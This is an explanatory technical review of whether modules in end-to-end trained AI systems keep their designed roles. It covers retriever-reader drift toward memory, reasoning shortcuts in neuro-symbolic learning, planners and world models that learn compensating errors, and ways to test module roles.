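# Do named submodules keep their intended meaning under end-to-end training?

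## What does it mean for a named module to keep its role?

Many AI systems are made of several trained parts, or modules, and engineers usually name each one after the job they built it to do. A common example is a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. One module, the retriever, looks for relevant passages. Another, the reader, receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. The reader is usually a language model, so it already holds many facts from earlier training. Suppose someone asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The reader can learn from the passages that both are in California and answer yes. It can also ignore the passages and answer yes from memory, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it used them.

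*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) uses this example and reports that training on final answers alone made a reader rely less on the passages and more on memory, while its accuracy rose. A reader that answers from memory is right only while its memory agrees with the documents, so the retriever no longer serves its purpose once someone updates the collection.

A module is a part of a larger system that has its own inputs, outputs and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or at least its own prompt. Its nominal role is the job the designer gave it. Its functional role is what it actually computes and how the rest of the system uses the result. A retriever's functional role therefore changes if the reader module stops using its passages, even if it still finds the same excellent ones, because the retriever no longer supplies the evidence for the answer.

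This worry predates language-model pipelines. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) imagined an agent with separate modules for vision, memory, planning and motor control, and pointed out that the designer intends these roles and the wiring suggests them, but nothing in the training enforces them. Because neural networks are opaque, it is also hard to check afterwards whether the modules have taken on their roles.

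### Never learned, lost, or limited to familiar inputs

A module may never have learned its role. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that run a sentence as a small program, with one module per step. For "All the dogs are black", a "find" module should locate every dog in a picture, and a "filter" module should then keep the black ones. One network correctly judged the sentence false, but its "find" module missed a dog because the two steps had merged into one. These modules had learned from final answers from the start, so "find" probably had no earlier skill to lose.

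In role drift, a module learns its nominal role but departs from it later in training, while the whole system's score holds or rises. The reader that shifted from passages to memory is an example, since it had followed the passages fairly well before the final stage of training.

A module may perform its role only on familiar inputs. A world model, which is meant to predict how an environment responds to actions, tends to be reliable near situations that its training data covered. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that its predictions become less realistic the further one runs it from those situations, because each step's error feeds into the next.

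A test of the finished system cannot show whether a module never had its intended role or lost it during training, so checking this requires a saved copy from earlier in training. A module that works only on ordinary data will still pass a test on held-out data of the same kind.

### How one final score trains every module

End-to-end training adjusts all the trainable modules together to improve a single final objective. The objective is usually a loss, a number that measures how wrong the final output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. It then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

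Take two modules in a row. The first turns an input x into an intermediate result m = a·x, and the second turns that into the output y = b·m. The loss is L = ½(y − t)², where t is the correct output. The chain rule gives the first module's gradient:

∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂m) · (∂m/∂a) = (y − t) · b · x

With x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and t = 12, the output is 6 and the gradient is −6 · 3 · 1 = −18, so training raises a. If b is −3 instead, the output is −6, the gradient is −18 · −3 · 1 = +54, and training lowers a. The input and the correct answer are the same in both cases, but training moves a in opposite directions because the second module is different. No term in the formula compares the first module's output, m, with a correct value. A designer who wants such a term has to add it as an auxiliary loss on m.

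This calculation needs a chain of differentiable steps, which breaks when modules pass written text to each other. Cao and colleagues trained their modules by reinforcement learning instead. The system attempts each question several times, and training makes the text each module wrote in the better attempts more likely. Each module had its own small set of trainable weights (an adapter), so no gradient passed between modules, but all the trained modules shared one reward. Training like this, which rewards only the final answer or return, is called outcome-only training.

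Glasmachers also showed that modules can severely interfere with each other's training. The experiment chained tiny networks, each of which only had to copy its input through a narrow layer. One network alone learned this easily, but each added network multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five in the chain, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within a billion gradient computations. A poor final score exposes this kind of failure, but modules that divide the work in an unplanned way can still score well.

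### The reinforcement learning needed to follow the evidence

Much of the research concerns agents that act in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The discount γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

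Murphy illustrates this with three squares in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Entering the goal pays 1 and everything else pays 0. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that heads straight for the goal, the square next to it has value 1, the one before that 0.9, and the furthest 0.81. Each value follows from its neighbour's, which is what the Bellman equation states in general:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The Bellman update puts a guess for V into the right-hand side to get a new guess. If γ is below 1, repeating the update for all states converges to the true values from any starting guess.

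An agent rarely knows all the probabilities, so it updates from single experiences, moving V(s) a fraction η of the way towards r + γV(s′). The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses the example of a drive home from the office, with minutes in place of rewards and γ = 1. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The target for the highway exit is now 10 + 10 = 20, and with η = ½ the estimate rises from 15 to 17.5. The trip from the exit actually took 23 minutes, so waiting for the real outcome before updating would have moved the estimate to 19. Bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own later estimate, is quick, but its targets are partly guesses.

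Three names for modules come from this framework. A critic estimates value. A planner chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences, so it needs a world model. Many agents also have an actor, a network that holds the policy and picks actions directly.

### Ways in which modules depend on each other

Shared gradients are the most direct form of coupling. Murphy describes designs that train a world model and a planner jointly, so errors in the estimated values propagate back through the planning computation and change the model. Training then strengthens whatever in the model helps the planner estimate values accurately, whether or not it improves the model's predictions of the next state.

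Modules with separate losses can still affect each other through data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent whose world model has its own loss for predicting observations, rewards and its own internal codes. The agent's actor and critic learn from trajectories that the world model generates. The actor also selects the agent's actions in the real environment, and the resulting experience becomes the world model's training data. If the actor avoids a region, the world model gets no training data from it, even though no gradient passes between the two modules. The world model can then easily end up working only on familiar inputs.

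One module may also supply another's targets. DreamerV3 contains an encoder, which turns each observation into a compact code, and a predictor, which forecasts the next code. If training minimized only prediction error, the encoder could give every observation the same code, making the forecasts perfect but useless, a failure called collapse. One common defence is the stop-gradient, which *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) describes as a copy of a quantity that has the same value but that differentiation treats as a constant. DreamerV3 computes the mismatch between code and forecast twice, once with the stop-gradient on the code, so that training adjusts only the forecast, and once with it on the forecast, so that training adjusts only the code. The second term has a tenth of the weight of the first. Further terms make the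 codes retain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The temporal-difference update for a critic has a stop-gradient built in, since it treats the target as fixed although the critic produced part of it.

A stop-gradient can also keep one task's loss from changing a module meant for another task. In *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (2026), language losses train a component that reads an encoder's symbols, but a stop-gradient keeps those losses from changing the encoder. Without the stop-gradient, the variety of symbols fell in all three runs, by 7.9 percentage points with a spread of 6.2. With only three runs and that much spread, the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

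However, blocking a harmful signal does not give a module's output a meaning. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) makes this point about planners that pick actions by the distance between a predicted code and the goal's code. A safeguard against collapse does not ensure that those distances mean anything. LeWorldModel, a model of this type, scored between 0.39 and 0.59 at identifying irreversible transitions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which trains the encoder first and then fits the predictor to its fixed outputs, scored between 0.95 and 1.00. That method also trains the encoder on a different principle, so the order of training may explain little of the gain.

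That method is an example of the remaining kind of coupling, a frozen partner, which is a module whose parameters no longer change while other modules learn. Freezing prevents drift in the module's own computation but does not ensure that the module keeps its role in the system. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the retriever was a fixed term-matching program, yet the reader still came to disregard its passages.

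### Tests of what a module does

The most direct test compares a module's output with the ground truth. Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each step for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with text. In the pictures, a module got credit for an object if it gave more than 50% probability to a box that sufficiently overlapped the one an annotator had drawn. The researchers also supplied the correct program, so that parsing errors would not count against the modules. This kind of test requires outputs that people can read and label, which rules out most internal codes. It also doesn't establish that later modules use a correct output.

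Researchers use probes to study internal codes. A probe is usually a small classifier trained afterward to read a specified property from a module's internal state. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a successful probe shows that the state carries the information in a form the system could use. The system may not use it, however, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) illustrates. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one model's states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. In a separate comparison, starting from random word representations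 reduced the probe's accuracy for that design from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

A probe can also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the module's state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a control in which researchers train the probe on random labels that it can learn only by memorising. A powerful probe may do well on these too, in which case its success on the real property is little evidence that the state encodes it, while a weak probe may miss information that is there. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the input to a deterministic network determines every later state, so researchers should test how well the property can be reconstructed from the input alone before concluding that the module computed it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes predicting the internal state from known properties, which answers the complementary question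 of what makes up the state.

To learn whether a system uses a piece of information, one has to intervene on that information. Belinkov describes experiments that erase a property from a network's states and then measure performance on the original task. In one, erasing properties that probes could detect very well had little effect. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which using a probe to adjust the states improved a language model's grammar on sentences chosen to test it, so probes do sometimes find information that a model relies on.

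The usual intervention on a whole module is a swap test, which replaces the module, its input or its partner and checks whether behaviour changes as the module's nominal role predicts. The replacement may be a counterfactual input, which alters one fact so that the right response changes in a known way. Cao and colleagues edited a passage to place Mount Diablo in Nevada, which should change the reader's answer from yes to no. A reader that still answers yes is correct about the real world, but it counts as failing the test if we have already decided that the passage should override the model's memory. They also substituted unrelated passages, in which a faithful reader should find no answer.

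Ablation, the removal of a part or an input, is cruder because it shows that a system depends on something but not how. The same researchers trained a second system, in which one module splits a question into simpler ones for another module to answer, and then removed all its passages. Accuracy dropped to 0.05 for a version whose question-splitter had started writing answers into the questions, and to 0.08 for a version held to its role. Both versions needed the passages, but the first copied answers from them while the second reasoned over them.

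Any intervention can also feed a module an input it would never receive in use. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny, unnatural change to the state going into a visual world model could make it predict reaching the goal in a single step, even from far away. Planning with the same model succeeded once their method stopped searching in the direction of such changes. An odd response to an artificial input is therefore weak evidence about what a module does with real ones, and a researcher who edits internal states should check that the edited state resembles one the system actually produces.

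## Why does a good final score leave a module's role open?

A final score depends only on what the whole system outputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose one module, g, turns the input x into an intermediate result, and another, f, turns that result into the output f(g(x)). Choose any reversible recoding h, such as swapping two names or changing a sign. Then replace g with a module that computes h(g(x)), and replace f with one that undoes the recoding before doing its old work. The output is now

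f(h⁻¹(h(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h. Every input gives the same output as before, so more training data cannot help, but something different now passes between the modules.

The earlier example has two modules, m = a·x and y = b·m, with x = 1 and a correct output of 12. Any a and b whose product is 12 give zero loss. With small steps, training from a = 2 and b = 3 ends near a = 3.12 and b = 3.84, while training from a = 2 and b = −3 ends near a = −3.12 and b = −3.84. Both systems multiply x by 12, but m has opposite signs in the two. If the designer had called m "temperature", a higher m would mean hotter in one system and colder in the other, and only the starting values determine which system training produces. This is a case of underspecification, where the training objective has several equally good solutions that differ in some way the designer cares about.

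Fixing f reduces this freedom. If b stays at 4, only a = 3 gives the right output. In general, any change h to g's output must then leave f's output the same, so that f(h(g(x))) = f(g(x)) on the training inputs. Such a change need not be reversible, because h can map two values to one if f treats them alike. Value equivalence is an example, in which a world model gives the right value calculations without having to match the environment in other respects. Limits on what the modules can compute also help, since the modules must be able to compute both the recoded g and the adjusted f. Requiring a and b to be positive rules out the sign flip but still allows both a = 3, b = 4 and a = 6, b = 2. The most direct remedy is to score g's own output, because only one value of a gives the correct m.

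### Learned concepts under fixed rules

The best-developed theory of this problem concerns neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network turns raw input, such as an image, into named concepts, and logical rules derive the final label from those concepts. People usually write the rules in advance, so f is fixed, but they seldom label the concepts because labeling is expensive. In a standard exercise, the network names the digit in each of two handwritten images and the rule adds them, but the only training label is the sum.

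*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. The definition excludes networks that only need more training. A better optimizer won't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut already fits the labels as well as possible.

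They also give a way to count shortcuts. Write c for the true concepts in an input, α(c) for the concepts that the network outputs, and β for the rule. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every combination c that occurs in training. One counts the maps α that satisfy this and subtracts one for the correct map. Here α is the recoding h from the general argument, with f fixed. The count assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network always gives the same output for the same true concepts.

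### Addition and exclusive-or

In a version of the exercise with only the digits 0 and 1, one network reads each image separately. It can name the two digits in four ways. The table shows the label each naming produces under addition and exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match.

| How the network names 0 and 1 | Sum for (0,1) | Sum for (0,0) | XOR for (0,1) | XOR for (0,0) | XOR for (1,1) |
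|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the training set for addition contains only the pair (0,1), a network that swaps 0 and 1 still gives the right sum, and this swap is the only shortcut. Adding the pair (0,0) rules it out, because the swapped network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 where the label is 0. Under exclusive-or, the swapped network gives the right label for every possible pair, so even training on all of them doesn't rule out the shortcut.

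Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give a larger example of the same kind in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all the shortcuts. The network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10, the other sums containing 5 then determine 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

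These examples depend on the network reading each image separately. A network that receives both images at once can output the two digits in reverse order, which never changes their sum. It can also map each true pair to any pair with the same label. In two-bit exclusive-or, two pairs produce each label, so each of the four true pairs can map to either of two pairs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. In general, a label that M combinations can produce multiplies the number of maps by M to the power M. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion.

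### Right labels with wrong concepts

The theory shows that shortcuts exist, but training might still avoid them. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does, using three ways of connecting a network to rules. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each label from the rules, the Semantic Loss penalizes outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks do something similar with degrees of truth. One task was digit addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. With these pairs, a network can exchange even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. Another task used real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of positive outputs that are correct with the share of true cases that the network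 finds.

| Task and method | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits, Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10, so the near-zero scores on the digit task mean the networks misnamed the digits consistently. A little direct supervision can raise such scores a lot. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave DeepProbLog one labelled example per concept and a network that compares new images with those examples, its concept score on a version of this task rose from 4 to 96.

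The driving results are harder to interpret because the network's label score was only 71.4. It was therefore not at the optimum that the definition requires, and some of its concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes. Even a network trained directly on labelled concepts reached only about 60, partly because some of the labels were poor. Measured against that network rather than a perfect score, the gap to explain is about 21 points instead of 60. That is still large, and the errors look like shortcuts because, for some actions, the network gave the same output for every true combination of concepts.

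The best-known example of a reasoning shortcut also involves driving, but it is hypothetical rather than measured. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops the car whenever it should, so it predicts every label correctly, even on exhaustive data. If the same network were installed in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in emergencies, the ambulance would not stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

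Renaming a module's outputs afterwards can fix some consistent private codes. It would work for the swapped digits, once someone with labelled examples had noticed the swap, but not for a network that has merged two concepts, because its output doesn't distinguish them. Until someone finds the error, it also affects anything that relies on the names. For example, an engineer might formally prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would only cover whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

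### How hard is it to rule out shortcuts?

A designer with explicit rules could in principle look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a search for an assignment of names that differs from the intended one but satisfies all the same constraints. The paper mostly considers one-to-one assignments, in which every output gets its own name.

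They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut can be checked quickly, but showing that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of assignments. Deciding whether a shortcut exists is therefore NP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof turns any such formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one for one to the formula's solutions, so a fast method for finding shortcuts in every task would also solve every logical formula quickly, which no one knows how to do.

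These results concern the worst case, and practical tasks can be much easier. On eight benchmark tasks, the search took roughly half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000 alternatives. The even-and-odd digit task had 35 shortcuts, only one of them one-to-one. Both driving tasks reached the 10,000 limit, but the researchers described each with just a few synthetic examples, and a full training set could exclude many alternatives.

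Takemura and colleagues also show why a quick manual check can miss a shortcut. Suppose three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, so a designer who checks only pairwise swaps will find nothing wrong. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the constraints as well as (0, 1, 2) does. Knowing the correct value of any one output would rule out both wrong assignments.

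This kind of analysis needs explicit rules, so it does not carry over directly to a pipeline of language models, but the composition argument still applies. If one model writes questions and another answers them, the first can change how it writes and the second can change how it reads to match, leaving the final answers the same.

### Does simplicity or architecture favour the intended meaning?

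A natural reply is that most of these alternatives are contrived, and that training tends to produce the intended meaning because it is simpler or suits the architecture.

A preference for simpler networks doesn't favor the correct names over swapped ones. A network that calls 0 "1" and 1 "0" is the correct network with its two output units exchanged, so it has the same size and the same weights in a different order. Standard random initialization also draws the weights of both output units from the same distribution. In two-bit exclusive-or, every starting point that leads to the correct names therefore has an equally likely counterpart, with the output units exchanged, that leads to the swapped names. Among runs that solve the task with one shared digit network, we should expect about half to end up with the names swapped.

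Simplicity may even favour a shortcut that merges concepts, because a network with one code for everything that requires a stop has less to learn than one that separates pedestrians from red lights. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic models often collapse concepts into a few combinations, as the driving network did. This is consistent with a preference for simpler solutions but doesn't test it directly.

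The evidence for changing the architecture is stronger. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all possible pairs of digits until they had 30 nearly optimal ones for each method. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that received both images together learned shortcuts, while none of those that read each image separately did. Separate processing also removed all shortcuts from a three-bit version of exclusive-or, where flipping every bit changes the label and so isn't a shortcut. But the networks in the even-and-odd task also read each image separately, and they still misnamed nearly every digit. Separate processing prevented shortcuts only when the rule and the data excluded the remaining alternatives.

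The same is true of the proofs that shortcuts are absent. In the simplest case, every combination of concepts has its own label. Marconato and colleagues give the rule 2A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so each of the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 identifies one combination. The rule "A or B" gives the label 1 to three combinations. A rule like 2A + B guarantees the right concepts if every label occurs in training, but only because the labels already identify the concepts, so the designer has in effect supervised them.

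A more general theorem gives two conditions under which any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts for the kinds of input that occur in training. The first is that the count is zero. That count covers only networks that commit to one combination, and a network could instead spread its probability over several. The second condition is therefore that spreading probability over combinations with different labels lowers the probability of the best label. DeepProbLog meets this second condition.

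There is also a guarantee for networks with a low but nonzero label error. It requires one shared network that reads k inputs separately, and a rule that gives different labels to different repeated inputs. Addition qualifies because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but exclusive-or does not because it gives both pairs the same label. The concept error is then at most of the order of the k-th root of the label error. For example, if the network reads 0 as 1 one time in ten, it will misread both images in a (0,0) pair about one time in a hundred. Under such a rule, that double mistake always produces a wrong label, even if single mistakes do not. A label error of 1% can therefore occur with a concept error of around 10%. The training data must also include repeated inputs, because a network that sees only (0,1) can read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 without any label error.

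All of this assumes that the rules are correct and fixed. In many systems the second module learns too, which restores much of the freedom in the original argument. Suppose a system must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training pairs never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. It could reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every kind of training pair and −1 for the missing kind. Marconato and colleagues call such combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules joint reasoning shortcuts, and note that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Labelling the concepts does not fully solve the problem, since a system may learn the right concepts and still learn the wrong rule. A learned second module can also use extra information about the answer that leaks through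 the concept scores.

The reply is more plausible for modules that have already learned their concepts elsewhere. A pretrained image model has matched huge numbers of pictures with captions, which it would have done badly without separating common colours and shapes, so it starts much closer to the intended meaning than a random network does. However, Marconato and colleagues point to studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. A module that starts close to its intended meaning can also move away from it during further training on final answers. If another division of work scores equally well, the modules can move towards it without lowering the score. If it scores better, training will push them towards it, as it did with the reader that came to rely on memory instead of its passages.

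## Do models learn to correct for the planner or filter that uses them?

A planner with a predictable fault may do better with a wrong model than with an accurate one, because an error in the model can offset the fault. Training on final performance then pushes the model towards that error. Detecting this requires knowing the system's true behaviour, so the clearest evidence comes from small simulated worlds.

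Karkus, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning*, built robot systems from differentiable modules that implement standard algorithms for planning and estimating location. The algorithms stay fixed, and training adjusts only the models they use. The conventional method fits each model to data by scoring its predictions, whereas a Differentiable Algorithm Network trains the models end to end on the robot's final actions.

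### Two puddle problems

One of their examples is a grid of nine squares, with a reward for reaching the apple and penalties for entering the puddles.

| A (start) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D (puddle) | E (puddle) | F |
| G (apple) | H | I |

The safe route, A–B–C–F–I–H–G, takes six moves. The planner applies the Bellman update once for each step it looks ahead. With six updates and an accurate model, it finds the safe route. With only four, the apple's reward can't propagate back to A along that route, so the planner finds no way around the puddles, however accurate its model is.

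Joint training solved this without changing the planner. The learned transition model predicted that moving right from A would take the robot to C instead of B. If every prediction skips a square like this, the route has only three steps (A to C, C to I, I to G), which is within the planner's limit. The real robot still moves one square at a time and chooses a new move at each square, so it stays on the safe route.

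In the other example, each move fails with probability 0.4, leaving the robot where it was. The robot can't observe its position after the start. It needs to move right from A to B before going down, because there is a puddle below A. The best strategy is to repeat the move right until it has almost certainly worked. A filter tracks the probability of each position, but the planner uses only the most likely one. After one attempt to move right, the most likely position is B, with probability 0.6, so the planner sends the robot down. If the robot is still at A, going down leads into the puddle.

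Karkus and colleagues report that training raised the modelled failure rate above 0.5, but not its exact value. The filter's most likely position after one move is then still A, so the planner moves right again. If the modelled failure rate is f, and extra moves right from B have no effect, the filter's probability that the robot is still at A after n moves is fⁿ. The planner goes down once this falls below one half. An f between 0.5 and about 0.71 therefore produces two moves right, reducing the true probability of still being at A to 0.4² = 0.16. An f between about 0.71 and 0.79 produces three, reducing it to 0.064. All values within each range produce the same behaviour, so the learned rate no longer estimates how often moves fail.

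### Corrections in a larger system

The same researchers then trained a simulated robot to reach goals in random 19 × 19 mazes and tested it in 500 new ones. The table shows how often it reached the goal.

| Limitation of the system | Models trained separately | Models trained through the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Planner looks only 25 steps ahead | 59.0% | 97.8% |
| Movement model ignores walls | 34.2% | 100% |
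| Robot's location is uncertain, but the planner assumes that the next move will reveal it | 63.8% | 99.6% |

With the short planning horizon, the learned model again predicted longer moves than the robot made. When the movement model ignored walls, training inflated the penalty for collisions, which kept the robot further from obstacles. When the location was uncertain, training inflated the penalty for staying put, so the robot no longer got stuck in one place.

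Some of the gain may come from the training data. The separate models learned from labelled examples of movements, observations and rewards, while the jointly trained models learned by imitating near-optimal routes, which also contain information about good decisions. The researchers describe how the learned models changed but don't measure their prediction error. Because these planning models were trained on the robot's actions from the start, they are examples of modules that never learned the role they were named for, rather than of role drift.

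### Wrong rewards can help an approximate planner

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, tested directly whether a wrong model can help. Their network combines a location filter with QMDP, an approximate planner that assumes the next move will reveal the robot's location. QMDP calculates each action's value at every possible position, averages these values weighted by the probability of each position, and picks the action with the highest average. It does not consider whether an action would help the robot find out where it is.

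Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in place A or place B, and staying put is worth 5 in both. Turning left is worth 7 in A and 1 in B, and turning right is worth 1 in A and 7 in B. Each turn averages 4, so the planner stays put. If the robot sees nothing new while it stays there, it makes the same choice every time and never moves.

In a 29 × 29 maze task, QMDP with the correct model reached the goal in 63.2% of trials. The researchers then changed the model's rewards by hand. Multiplying the penalty for staying put by 20 raised success only to 65.0%. Multiplying it by 50, and the penalty for right turns by 10, raised success to 93.0%. The average score under the original rewards rose from 1.09 to 4.96, so the robot got better at the original task. The larger right-turn penalty was meant to break the symmetry between left and right, but because the penalty for staying put changed at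 the same time, the test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

This proves that a wrong model can help, but it involved no training. The trained network reached 98.0% on the same task and may have learned a similar correction, but the learned models that the paper examines come from a different task, an 18 × 18 grid with movement and sensor errors. The learned rewards there were sensible, positive at the goal and negative at obstacles. The learned movement models were less sensible. The filter and the planner each had one, and training made them differ even though both were supposed to describe the same robot. In the planner, the predicted effect of an action didn't match the effect of the real action with the same number.

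On that grid, QMDP with the correct model succeeded in 98.1% of trials and the trained network in 98.8%, so there was little left to correct. Part of the mismatch may instead come from the network using its own internal labels for the actions. Its final layer, which turns the planner's action values into real actions, could undo this relabelling.

The gains also depended on training the network only on QMDP's successful attempts. When the researchers included the failures, the network did no better than QMDP.

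### A filter that overestimates noise

*Differentiable Particle Filters* (Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock, 2018) compared learned models against a known level of noise. A particle filter represents a robot's possible positions as a cloud of points. At each step, a motion model moves every point by the measured movement plus random noise. A measurement model then weights each point by how well the latest camera image fits that position. Points with high weights multiply, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

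When the researchers trained the motion model individually, its noise estimate matched the true noise. Joint training caused measurable role drift by making the model overestimate the noise, even when they had first trained it individually, but the filter located the robot better.

A likely reason is that the filter has few points, only 100 in training. If they are too tightly clustered, there may be none near the robot's real position, and extra noise spreads them out. Robotics experts had already found by trial and error that exaggerating uncertainty helps. But joint training also changed the measurement model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra noise.

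An estimate counted as an error if it was further from the true position than the length of the robot's average step. In all three test mazes, joint training gave lower error rates than individual training, and individual training followed by joint training gave the lowest. In one maze, the filter trained in both stages had an error rate of 1.6%, compared with 6.0% for a general-purpose recurrent network. The researchers also tested the filter on 40 minutes of video from a real car:

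| Training | Position error (metres per metre) | Rotation error (degrees per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| Joint | 0.175 | 0.052 |
| Individual, then joint | 0.167 | 0.041 |

The position errors have standard errors of about 0.04, so two-stage training is clearly better than individual training only for rotation. Individual training probably helps because it gives each model direct feedback on its own task, which the final score provides only indirectly. However, individual training did not keep the noise estimate accurate once joint training began.

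Jonschkowski and colleagues argue that the parts remain explainable after joint training. The motion model still spreads the points further after larger movements, and the measurement model still gives high weights to the true position and to places that look like it. This supports their claim about the kind of job each part does, which the fixed algorithm largely guarantees, but not about the exact values. They themselves describe the jointly trained measurement models as effective but not accurate.

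The researchers also changed how the robot moved between training and testing. A filter trained on a wandering robot had a 5% error rate when the robot took shortest paths. The error rate was 26% when the filter was trained on shortest paths and tested on wandering. The recurrent network's error rate rose above 80% when the robot's behaviour changed. Individually trained filters had just as much trouble going from shortest paths to wandering, so the researchers attribute the difficulty to the smaller range of places that the shortest-path robot visited. The module works less well on unfamiliar inputs, and joint training doesn't seem to be the cause.

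### Prediction error and decision quality

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to improve the decisions that an optimizer makes from its predictions. Research in this area has since measured both the predictor's accuracy and the quality of the resulting decisions. The usual measure of decision quality is regret, which is how much worse the outcome is when the optimizer uses the predicted values instead of the true ones.

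*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) trained linear models to predict the costs of 40 roads on a grid. A solver then used the predictions to choose the route with the lowest total cost. In the hardest version, the true costs followed a pattern that a linear model couldn't capture, so some error was unavoidable. The table compares a model trained for accuracy with two trained for good decisions, one with the established method SPO+ and the other with the paper's own method, PEAR. The researchers then reused the models for trips between the other two corners, with the vertical roads reversed.

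| Training | Prediction error | Regret on original trip | Regret on new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 4.59 | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| For decisions, SPO+ | 6.24 | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| For decisions, PEAR | 5.23 | 4.2% | 21.4% |

A model's errors can stay hidden until the trip changes. Suppose its predictions are 2 units too low for every road into a junction and 2 units too high for every road out. Any route through the junction uses one road in and one road out, so the errors cancel and the solver still chooses the best route. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain smoothness conditions, errors that cannot affect the decision contribute nothing to the gradient of regret, so training on decisions doesn't correct them. If some of the roads reverse direction, a route may use two roads whose errors add up instead of cancelling.

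Training for decisions can produce such errors even when it barely improves the decisions. In the easiest version of the task, where a linear model could predict the costs almost perfectly, SPO+ reduced regret only from 0.14% to 0.12%. On the new trip, its regret was 9.4%, while the accuracy-trained model's stayed at 0.14%. But training for decisions doesn't always transfer worse. When the researchers reduced the capacity after training in a task of choosing items to pack, regret was 2.0% for SPO+, 1.6% for PEAR and 4.3% for the accuracy-trained model.

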